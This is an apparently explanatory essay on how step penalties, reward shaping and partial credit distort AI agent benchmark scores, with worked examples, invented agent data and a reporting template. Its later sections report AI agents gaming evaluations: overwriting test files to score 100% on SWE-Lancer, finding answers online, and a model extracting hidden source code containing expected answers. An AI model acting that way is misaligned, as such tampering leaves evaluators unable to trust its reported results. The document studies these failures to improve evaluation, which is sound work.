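The rule also covers runs that the evaluator cuts off, because shaping normally subtracts a state's potential on the next move, and a run that has ended has no next move (Müller and Kudenko, 2025, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

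*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) makes an exception for runs that reach the step limit, letting them keep their ordinary potential. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, only about 4% of that potential remains in the total. An undiscounted evaluation would keep all of it, so an evaluator can't safely make the same exception.

### An invariant step charge costs every run the same

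Under reward-shaping theory, a per-step penalty for waste always changes what counts as good performance. A simple potential function shows why.

Let $S$ be the step limit, $t$ the number of steps taken so far and $c$ the charge per step. Suppose the potential is $c(S-t)$, the cost of the steps that remain, and drops to zero when the run ends. Each ordinary step lowers the potential by $c$, so it costs the agent $c$. If the run ends at step $n$, the last step removes all the potential that is left and costs $c(S-n+1)$. The total charge is

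$$c(n-1) + c(S-n+1) = cS$$

The number of steps has disappeared. With a charge of 0.01 and a limit of 50, the four runs used at the start to compare success rate with a step penalty come out as follows:

| Run | Charge before the last step | Charge for the last step | Total charge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 10 steps | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Success in 50 steps | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
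| Failure after 5 steps | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Failure after 50 steps | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

These scores are the plain success scores minus 0.50. With the flat penalty, the quick failure scored 0.45 higher than the slow one because that penalty left out the extra 0.45 that the invariant rule subtracts on the last step.

This holds for any potential that is zero at the end of the run, because the shaping terms over an undiscounted run then sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every agent starts the task in the same state, so every agent's score shifts by the same amount and the agents are still ranked by success rate. A step penalty can therefore affect how agents compare only if it changes the objective.

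Müller and Kudenko also point out that, when rewards are discounted, subtracting the same amount from every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential that never drops to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.01 per step, that potential is 1. An invariant version would therefore subtract 1 point on the last step, as much as a completed task is worth. Without that final penalty, the agent can reduce its total penalty by ending the run early.

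Developers can accept these conditions because they use the shaped reward only for training. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, in the classical setting, the original objective remains the standard for evaluation. The added rewards can help the training algorithm because it receives them step by step, but they cancel in the total, which is all that a run-level score contains.

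An evaluator may want to change the objective, for example to support a claim about efficiency. One of the two remedies for quitting penalises every failed run as if it had used the full step limit. This is equivalent to applying the invariant penalty to all runs and then reducing it for successful runs according to their unused steps, so it changes the objective only by favouring faster successes. The evaluator has to defend that preference on its merits and can't claim that the penalty is neutral.

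### Partial credit and progress rate

Progress rate is the share of a task's subgoals that an agent completes, averaged over all tasks. For each task, an evaluator can use either the share in the final state or the highest share reached during the run.

If the potential of a state is the share of subgoals completed, the progress measured at the end of a run is the potential of its final state. Under Grześ's rule, any run that stops short of the goal would lose this credit. An evaluator who lets the agent keep it changes the objective, and can make it worthwhile for the agent to stop in a state with high potential.

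Suppose an agent has filled in four of the five sections of an online form and saved the draft. The last section is on a page that crashes three times in ten, and each crash deletes the draft.

| Rule | Stop now | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 0.70 |
| Progress in the final state | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Highest progress reached | 0.80 | 0.94 |

An agent scored on success rate should continue, but one that can keep its progress credit scores better by stopping. Stopping may well be right if the user could finish the saved draft in a minute, but if the user needs a submitted form, the credit rewards the wrong decision. Scoring the highest progress reached removes the incentive to stop, but it does so by giving the agent 0.80 for a draft that no longer exists.

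If all tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* carry equal weight, about 34 of Claude Opus 4.8's 55 points came from tasks it didn't finish. A rule that preserved the success-only objective would take back all of those points.

Rewarding each visit to a useful state is riskier. Suppose a judge awards 0.10 whenever the agent opens the correct claim form, and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that alternately opens and closes the form for 50 steps gains 2.50 and loses 0.50, for a score of 2.00. An agent that opens the form once and submits the claim in 10 steps scores 1.00. Few evaluators would write such a rule on purpose, but a judge that scores each step separately, without checking whether the agent has already received credit for the same thing, could have the same effect.

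Giving credit for each subgoal only once prevents an agent from accumulating credit by repeating it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) caution in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-time bonus can still change which runs score best. The incomplete form is an example, because the agent earned credit for each section only once and still scored higher by stopping.

Taking the credit back also loses information. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, point out that if the only reward is for reaching the goal, a final potential of zero gives every run that misses the goal the same total, whether the agent nearly succeeded or made no progress.

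Cipollone and colleagues avoid this problem by training two learners on the same runs. The first learner receives the shaped reward, including the leftover final potential, and chooses the actions. The second receives only the original reward and provides the final policy. The shaped reward can then guide exploration without changing the definition of success. An evaluator can similarly publish progress rate and success rate side by side instead of adding them together.

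### How a charge per move changes the best behaviour

A small grid world from AI textbooks shows how the size of a step penalty changes the best policy. The grid has four columns and three rows. The exit in the top right corner is worth +1, and the exit directly below it is worth −1. A wall fills the square two to the left of the −1 exit. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is.

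*Lecture 18 on Markov Decision Process 1*, a set of course notes, describes the best policies in such a grid under headings that run from "When life is painful" to "When life is good". Life here means the reward or charge for each move. Solving the grid's equations without discounting gives these results for an agent on the free square between the wall and the −1 exit:

| Charge per move | Best action |
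|---|---|
| Less than about 0.027 | Push into the wall |
| Between about 0.027 and 1.65 | Move up, towards the +1 exit |
| More than about 1.65 | Walk into the −1 exit |

When the penalty per move is small, the best policy is to repeat a failed action, in this case pushing into the wall. Moving up carries a 10% risk of slipping into the −1 exit, while pushing into the wall carries none. Each push has a 20% chance of moving the agent safely up or down, so leaving the square takes five pushes on average. A detector for repeated failed actions would flag most of these pushes, although no policy does better. The exemption for random outcomes described earlier applies here.

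At the other extreme, the charge is so high that the agent accepts a bad ending to avoid further moves. Heading for the +1 exit takes 2.33 moves on average and ends with an average exit value of 0.75, because the agent sometimes slips into the −1 exit. Heading for the −1 exit takes an average of 1.38 moves and ends with an average exit value of −0.82. The agent gives up 1.57 points to save 0.95 moves, so heading for the −1 exit gives a higher total only when the charge exceeds about 1.65 per move.

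If the designer rewarded the agent for each move instead, the best policy would be to avoid both exits for as long as possible. A bonus for every step has the same effect in an evaluation where the agent decides when to finish.

The agent's ability is the same in all three rows of the table. A developer who trained an agent under each charge would get three different behaviours, each correct for its own objective. If the last move also incurred the charge for every unused move, the charge would no longer affect the choice.

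### What shaping does in training

The invariance proof covers only the best policy, which an agent in training may never find. Müller and Kudenko explain that for a basic learning algorithm, a fixed potential works like an initial guess at each state's value. A good guess speeds up learning and a bad one can slow it down, though neither changes the best policy.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the difference in 160 training runs on small grid mazes, with ten runs per condition. The agents could see only the area around them. In one maze, a line of lava with one gap separated the start from the goal, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. The researchers compared two potentials, one based on walking distance to the goal and the other on straight-line distance. Agents with the walking-distance potential learned faster than agents with no shaping. The straight-line potential gave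 no clear benefit, and agents trained with it stepped into the lava more than twice as often early in training.

The rule about final states helps explain the deaths. Both potentials were negative and rose towards zero as the agent approached the goal. Lava also ends the run, so stepping into it raised the potential to zero at once. Halfway along the path, a step into lava earned about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The shaping total for the whole run is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so lava is never the best choice. But an agent that is still learning receives the immediate bonus before it has any experience of the goal.

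The same study tested the bicycle mistake, a bonus for approaching the goal with no deduction for moving away. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares could earn about 2.0 in discounted reward, while the task gives at most 1. No agent learned the task in the 20 runs with this bonus. In another maze, some agents trained with the walking-distance potential, which is a proper potential, also got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus that discounting creates at every step, even when the agent stands still. Shifting the potential turned this bonus into a small penalty, but the loops remained, so their cause is still unclear.

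Many developers use shaping with no guarantee. Wang and colleagues had language models write reward functions for agents in grid worlds and simulated robots. These functions could include penalties for stagnation, and nothing made the shaping rewards cancel out over a run. In one task, the agent had to find a key and open a door. It succeeded in 2.3% of attempts without shaping and 97.6% with a reward function that the language model had revised using feedback from short training runs. In a task with a gap in a lava wall, the success rate was 64.4% without shaping, 38.2% with the language model's first reward function and 54.4% with the revised one. Results for the lava task varied by roughly 14 to 24 points between training runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

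These experiments don't isolate the stagnation penalties, so we can't tell whether the penalties helped, but the results do show why a rising shaped reward is poor evidence of learning. One of the two most common faults was reward flooding, Wang and colleagues' term for an agent collecting the added rewards without completing the task. Their software flags a possible case when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. An evaluator could use a similar check on any score that includes bonuses.

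The deduction for repeated observations that Dupty and colleagues used to train a language-model agent isn't potential-based either, since nothing offsets it at the end of a run. It changed the objective, but the agent still succeeded more often. Shorter runs alone would have been weaker evidence of improved ability. The Qwen3-8B agent that Chen and colleagues trained to stop repeating itself took far fewer steps but hardly succeeded more often. Reporting only the number of steps would have made this look like a large improvement in ability.

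Another approach is to score every step but make the scores add up to the outcome. In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer questions that require several searches. A second model writes a short checklist for each step, with items such as whether the search targets the right person, and scores the step between −1 and 1. Its training penalises the squared difference between the sum of a run's scores and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

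For example, a correct run with three searches and a final answer might receive 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The second search was redundant and gets a negative score, but the total is still 1. Another agent that skipped the redundant search would also total 1. The scores can show where a run wasted a step, but their sum can't rank the two agents by efficiency. In practice the sum may not equal the outcome exactly, because training only pushes it towards the outcome. If the sums of long runs tend to fall on one side of the outcome, the total will contain a hidden penalty or bonus for length. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the sums of short and long successes.

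ARCO had the highest share of exactly correct answers for both models on all three question sets, leading the next-best method by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points. Each test used 500 questions, which gives a single score a standard error of about two points, so most of the individual leads could be noise, but finishing first in all six tests is more convincing. Removing the written checklists and predicting the scores directly lowered Qwen3-4B's result on one question set from 42.8% to 39.8%, which suggests that the checklists helped beyond the step scores themselves.

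## Testing the rule and reporting its parts

Reward-shaping theory can show that a scoring formula might reward giving up, and an evaluator can check whether a particular rule does so on a given set of tasks, mostly by rescoring existing runs.

| Test | Result that counts against the rule |
|---|---|
| 1. Score agents that do nothing, quit at a fixed step or repeat one action | One of them beats an agent that completes tasks |
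| 2. Cut logged failures short | The score rises |
| 3. Insert harmless repeats into logged successes | The score changes although the rule is supposed to exempt them |
| 4. Vary the penalty and the step limit | The ranking changes between values that are equally easy to defend |
| 5. Continue runs that the agent ended | Enough of them succeed to repay the extra steps |
| 6. Compare results by task difficulty and agent software | An agent leads because of tasks it failed, or leads with only one piece of software |

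The first test comes from published work on benchmark design. Tests 2 to 5 check for the weaknesses described so far, and their worked examples use invented data.

### Agents that do nothing

An agent that does nothing should score zero. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that such an agent scores above zero on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a popular benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The benchmark grades each conversation by comparing the final database with the state it should be in.

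Some of the simulated customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is then an unchanged database, which an agent that returns only empty replies also produces. That agent passes 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The database check has what *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises as "unambiguous success criteria", but it gives the same mark to a correct refusal and to only empty replies.

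A step penalty makes the problem worse. If the GPT-4o agent took ten steps per task, a penalty of 0.01 per step would lower its score from 0.35 to 0.25, while the silent agent would keep its 0.38. The remedy suggested earlier for impossible tasks, requiring the agent to say that it can't carry out the request and why, works here too. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap in WebArena, a set of web tasks, where a language-model judge accepts an empty reply to questions that have no answer.

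A worse variant stops immediately and announces that it has finished. The announcement doesn't affect a database check, but it may lead a judge that reads the run to pass it. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used one small model as both agent and judge on τ-bench. The judge passed 17.3% of the failed runs with generic instructions and 11.5% with instructions developed from runs whose outcomes were known. The difference is three runs, and the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they agreed with the true outcome.

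Errors like these undermine the two remedies for quitting, which work only if every failure gets the same score. Suppose an evaluator subtracts 0.01 per step from successes only, and the judge passes 17.3% of runs in which the agent quits at step 5 and claims success. Quitting then scores 0.173 × 0.95, or about 0.16 on average, instead of 0. The real rate for such runs could be higher or lower, so it's worth scripting an agent that does this and measuring how often the judge passes it.

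An agent that repeats one useless action until it reaches the step limit tests both the scoring formula and the repetition detector, which should flag nearly all of its steps. Under a rule that penalizes repetition only in successful runs, this agent scores zero, the same as an agent that never starts. Its loops will be visible only if the evaluator reports them separately.

A script that plays back a known solution should get full marks. Zhu and colleagues recommend such a script to show that a task is set up correctly. If a penalty rule gives it less than full marks, the reference step count or the detector is probably wrong, unless the rule deducts marks for every step. In that case, the deduction should match the length of the solution.

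### Two agents on ten tasks

The next tests need logged runs. In this invented set, tasks are ordered by how many steps people need, and the step limit is 50. Agent B gives up after ten steps on each of the five longest tasks.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success in 8 | Success in 6 |
| 2 | Success in 10 | Success in 8 |
| 3 | Success in 12 | Success in 10 |
| 4 | Success in 14 | Success in 12 |
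| 5 | Success in 20 | Success in 14 |
| 6 | Success in 30 | Failure after 10 |
| 7 | Success in 40 | Failure after 10 |
| 8 | Failure after 50 | Failure after 10 |
| 9 | Failure after 50 | Failure after 10 |
| 10 | Failure after 50 | Failure after 10 |
| Total | 7 successes, 284 steps | 5 successes, 100 steps |

With a charge of 0.01 per step, A scores 0.416 and B scores 0.400.

For test 2, the evaluator shortens each of A's three failed runs from 50 steps to 10 and scores the runs again. A's score rises to 0.536, although it hasn't completed anything more. If the rule penalizes steps only in successful runs, A's score stays at 0.566. The score also stays the same if the rule penalizes every failure for the full 50 steps.

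A rise shows that the rule scores short failures above long ones, but it doesn't show that an agent would gain by quitting, since at step 10 the agent doesn't know which runs will fail. The evaluator should therefore make a second pass and cut every unfinished run at the same step, including those that went on to succeed. If A always quit at step 20, it would lose two of its seven successes, tasks 6 and 7. Its score would fall from 0.416 to 0.336 at 0.01 per step, but rise from 0.132 to 0.172 at 0.02 per step. A higher score despite the lost successes is much stronger evidence against the rule than the first pass could provide.

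Test 4 varies the penalty. The last column comes from resampling the tasks many times. Each resample is ten tasks drawn at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed, and both agents are scored on it.

| Charge per step | Agent A | Agent B | Draws in which A leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.500 | 89% (the rest are ties) |
| 0.005 | 0.558 | 0.450 | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.416 | 0.400 | 54% |
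| 0.02 | 0.132 | 0.300 | 13% |

With a deduction of 0.01 per step, A's lead of 0.016 has a standard error of about 0.13, making it little better than a coin toss. Distinguishing a gap that small from chance would take about 2,400 tasks of this kind. If the deduction applies only to successes, A leads in 89% of the draws, the same share as under the plain success rate.

The ranking reverses at a charge of about 0.011, so B wins if a completed task is worth fewer than 92 steps. This reversal is acceptable if the charge reflects real costs, as in the earlier expense-claim example. But if nobody can explain why the charge is 0.01 and not 0.02, the ranking reflects an arbitrary choice, and the evaluator should publish the reversal point instead of a winner.

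The step limit can also change which agent scores higher. An evaluator can imitate a lower limit by cutting the logged runs short, provided that the agents didn't know the limit and plan around it, but testing a higher limit requires new runs. At 0.01 per step, A scores 0.446 with a limit of 40, 0.386 with a limit of 30 and 0.336 with a limit of 20. B scores 0.400 at all three limits, so it loses at 40 but wins at 20 and at 30, the limit in the BrowserForge runs described at the start.

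Resampling tasks shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the set. If each agent attempts every task several times, all the attempts at a task should stay together when tasks are resampled. Treating five attempts at ten tasks as fifty separate tasks would make the result look more certain than it is.

### Adding harmless repeats

For test 3, the evaluator takes a successful run from the log and adds steps that a sensible agent might take, such as two checks on whether an export has finished. A rule that penalizes only repeated failed actions should leave the score unchanged. A flat penalty lowers A's score on task 1 from 0.92 to 0.90, while a ratio with a reference of 8 steps lowers it from 1.00 to 0.80. Whether that larger drop is acceptable depends on the claim the score is meant to support. It may be right for a comparison with people, but only if they didn't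 also have to check on the export.

The copied clicks suggested earlier for testing a detector can also test the formula. If an agent clicks a dead button three times and each repeat deducts 0.05, the two repeats should lower the score by exactly 0.10.

Testers can also use logs from real agents to decide what else to insert. In the runs that Kapoor and colleagues examined from two scientific coding benchmarks, agents almost always had at least one failed tool call during a task, even when they succeeded. Agents that corrected an error were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed as those that didn't. Taking explicit steps to verify a result, for example by writing a test, was associated with a success rate between 13% and 87% higher. These are correlations, and agents may find it easier to check their work on tasks they can do. Still, a rule that marks down a second look at a file,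 or one retry after an error, penalises behaviour that tends to appear in good runs.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose scanning logs for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged, because this requires no language model and so costs almost nothing. They warn that the scan would also flag ordinary waits for a page to load, and they haven't measured its accuracy. Inserting such waits into clean runs is a quick way to start measuring it.

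### Continuing the runs that stopped

Cutting runs short shows what an agent might gain by quitting, but not what it would have achieved by continuing. Test 5 therefore resumes the runs in which an agent gave up, as suggested earlier for runs ended by a repetition rule. This requires saving the machine's state whenever an agent gives up.

Suppose agents gave up on 200 of 500 runs. The evaluator resumes 40 of the 200, chosen at random, and 6 succeed. That suggests about 30 lost successes, or 6 percentage points of the success rate, though with only 40 resumed runs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 12 points. If the resumed runs took 25 more steps on average, that is about 167 extra steps per recovered success.

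With a penalty of 0.01 per step, one success offsets 100 steps, so the agents were right to stop under the rule. With a penalty of 0.005, a success offsets 200 steps, and they stopped too soon. The test counts against the rule if its penalty favors stopping when the people who need the work done would happily accept 167 steps.

Telling an agent to continue may also help it, since the message implies that the task isn't finished or that success is still possible, so a neutral message is better than an encouraging one. The evaluator can run the same tasks from the beginning with quitting disabled and see whether the two estimates agree.

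Without a penalty, agents seem to get stuck repeating actions more often than they stop too early. Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest decisive error in 122 failed computer-use runs. In 36, the agent kept repeating an action without noticing that it had no effect, and in another 20 it was stuck in a plan with no workable alternative. It stopped too early in only 8. In one run, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". The counts are rough because the two language models that made the initial diagnoses agreed only moderately on causes like these. The agents were also under ordinary scoring, and a step penalty could make them repeat less and quit more.

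### Task difficulty and agent software

Splitting the invented results by task length shows where B's lead comes from. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, B scores 0.056 higher than A on the five short tasks, which both agents complete. On the five long tasks, B scores 0.28 higher, although it completes none of them and A completes two. More than four fifths of B's overall lead therefore comes from tasks it did not complete, which is clear evidence against the rule.

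The evaluator should judge difficulty by something other than the agents' results, such as how many steps people need. Splitting results by difficulty also exposes faulty tasks. Zhu and colleagues advise looking for agents that consistently fail easy tasks, which may be impossible as set up, and for agents that succeed only on hard tasks, which may contain a shortcut. They found that 13 of 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld had stopped working properly because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's measured success rate on those tasks by 28 points. An agent may repeat a failed click on such a task because the evaluator has not kept the task working.

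The software used to run the model matters at least as much as task difficulty. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for one model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

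| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

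The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses run at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. Effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 with the Provider Adapter. An evaluator studying how reasoning affects efficiency would therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the harness. Maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both.

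ARC-AGI-3's score combines completed levels with action counts, so a total of 62.7% doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra left levels unfinished or took too many actions to finish them. With the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96.0% of levels. Much of the difference between the Standard and Provider Adapter scores came from what the software let the model remember, but someone who had seen only the Standard score might have concluded that it was slow to learn new games.

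Both scores are valid, and ARC Prize now reports both. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. A rule passes this part of the test if the ranking is the same under both. If the ranking changes, the result applies to the model and software together, and the evaluator should name both.

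Rankings can depend on the combination of model and harness. When Kapoor and colleagues tested two web-browsing harnesses, Claude models did better with one and OpenAI models with the other. Two of the pairings differed by only two percentage points in accuracy, but one cost $171 to evaluate and the other $1,577.

### When the verdict is wrong

These tests mostly rely on the grader's verdicts being correct. Dong and colleagues used two language models to check 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and two groups of people also checked 104 of those runs. They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval, 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result, and in 7 the task was broken. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information.

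The rates varied a lot between benchmarks. In WebArena, 5 of the 23 runs marked as failures were really successes, while the checker made no detectable errors on 24 failures from WorkArena, a set of office tasks. The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, but they show that an evaluator can't assume the checker is right.

Such errors bias an efficiency score against agents that take unusual routes. In OSWorld, the checkers rejected eight valid solutions that took a route the designers hadn't foreseen. An agent that takes such a route loses credit for the success and, under a flat penalty, also loses points for the steps. If the checker passes 50 of an agent's 100 runs, and 10.7% of the 50 failures were actually successes, the agent's real success rate is about 55%. The audit covered only failures, so it didn't measure how many successes were false. Quinn and colleagues' results suggest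 that false successes can be common too, at least when a small language model is the judge.

False successes are a particular danger for efficiency scores because cheating is often quick. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent located the answers to a benchmark online. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, without doing any of the work, by overwriting the test files. Such an agent may need only a few steps and would look extremely efficient. It therefore makes sense to start reading logs with the successes that took the fewest steps relative to the reference.

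After finding a cheating attempt, the evaluator has to decide how to count it, and that decision can matter more than the choice of formula. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

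| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Counting them as failures is METR's standard method, but METR considers none of the three figures robust. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

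Evaluators who end runs for repetition must choose whether to count those runs as failures or discard them, just as they must for runs that reach the step limit. In the invented set, A's success rate is 70% if its three runs at the step limit count as failures and 100% if the evaluator discards them, which removes the three longest tasks. The safest course is to decide before looking at the results that such runs will count as failures, and to also publish the success rate without them.

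Checking verdicts also depends on what the log contains. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of their language-model judges found 8 wrongly rejected successes, down from 14, and the other found 6, down from 10. Removing screenshots would also make it hard to tell whether a second click repeated a failed action or responded to a changed page.

### One number or several

A single score makes agents easy to rank, and anyone choosing an agent must eventually weigh speed against success. A single score works best when every part can be measured in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, which converts staff time, computing and model fees into dollars. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. On a public contest to train a small language model faster, six models had horizons between $0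 and $3,300.

Even here, the result depends on estimates that aren't visible in the final number. The estimate for humans is based on about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, at an assumed $150 an hour, and METR stresses that the resulting figure is very uncertain. If the assumed wage were lower, people would be competitive at smaller budgets and every positive horizon would shrink, even though the agents had done the same work.

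Several measures avoid the hidden weights and are often enough for a decision. In the nine benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues ran, fewer than a third of the models, on average, were on the frontier of accuracy and cost, so a buyer could rule out the rest immediately. The frontier includes using no agent at all, which has zero accuracy and zero cost. A step penalty that gives working agents negative scores ranks them below that option.

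Prices also change. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when cost was measured in tokens, but in only one when it was measured in dollars. If the evaluator publishes the parts of a score, readers can recalculate it with current prices, which they can't do from a single number.

When an evaluation has several measures, a developer can headline the most flattering one. Evaluators can limit this by choosing the main measure in advance. Dong and colleagues still recommend success rate as the main measure, reported with the cost per attempt and the cost per verified success, and this seems right for most claims about ability. A combined score should appear beside the success rate when somebody can defend its weights.

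Whichever measure comes first needs an interval. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An efficiency score has the same problem when most agents are close to its ceiling, as GPT-6 Astra is with the Provider Adapter.

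### A reporting template

Here is a report on the two invented agents. The loop ratios and restarts are additional invented figures, and each step costs $0.02.

| Item | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, with 95% interval | 70% (40–89%) | 50% (24–76%) |
| Unpenalised score | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| Penalised score (0.01 off per step) | 0.416 | 0.400 |
| Average steps on successes | 19.1 | 10.0 |
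| Average steps on the five tasks both completed | 12.8 | 10.0 |
| Loop ratio on successes | 6% | 0% |
| Loop ratio on failures | 40% | 4% |
| Reasons for stopping | 7 finished, 3 reached the limit | 5 finished, 5 gave up |
| Limits | 50 steps, no repetition rule | 50 steps, no repetition rule |
| Restarts by the agent | 3 | 0 |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 1 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.57 | $0.20 |
| Cost per success | $0.81 | $0.40 |

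The penalised scores are nearly equal, but the agents need different fixes. A loops heavily when it fails and would benefit from detecting sooner that an action has no effect. B needs to keep trying longer. On the tasks that both completed, A took only 28% more steps than B, although its average of 19.1 steps is nearly twice B's 10.0.

The unpenalised score has its own row because it differs from the success rate when a benchmark gives partial credit. The report should distinguish at least five reasons for stopping: a finished task, a decision to give up, the step limit, a repetition rule and a software fault. Kapoor and colleagues found obstacles such as crashing browsers and missing files in roughly 40% of failed runs on three benchmarks, so the report should count faults separately, including those that didn't end the run.

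Some tasks also have a deadline, such as a link that expires. For these, Dong and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on the speed of the computer. If the link stays available for $R$ chances to act and the agent uses it on chance $r$, the score is

$$\frac{R-r+1}{R}$$

and zero if it misses the link. An agent that clicks on the third of five chances gets 0.6. Two wasted steps matter a great deal here, whereas in a task without a deadline they might not matter at all.

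Below the table, the evaluator should define a step, give the detector's precision and recall, and state how often the grader was wrong in a sample of both passes and failures. The evaluator should also list the harness, model version, effort setting, prices and test date, since providers sometimes replace a model without changing its name. Releasing the complete runs, with screenshots and times, lets readers who would deduct 0.005 or 0.02 per step recalculate the scores.
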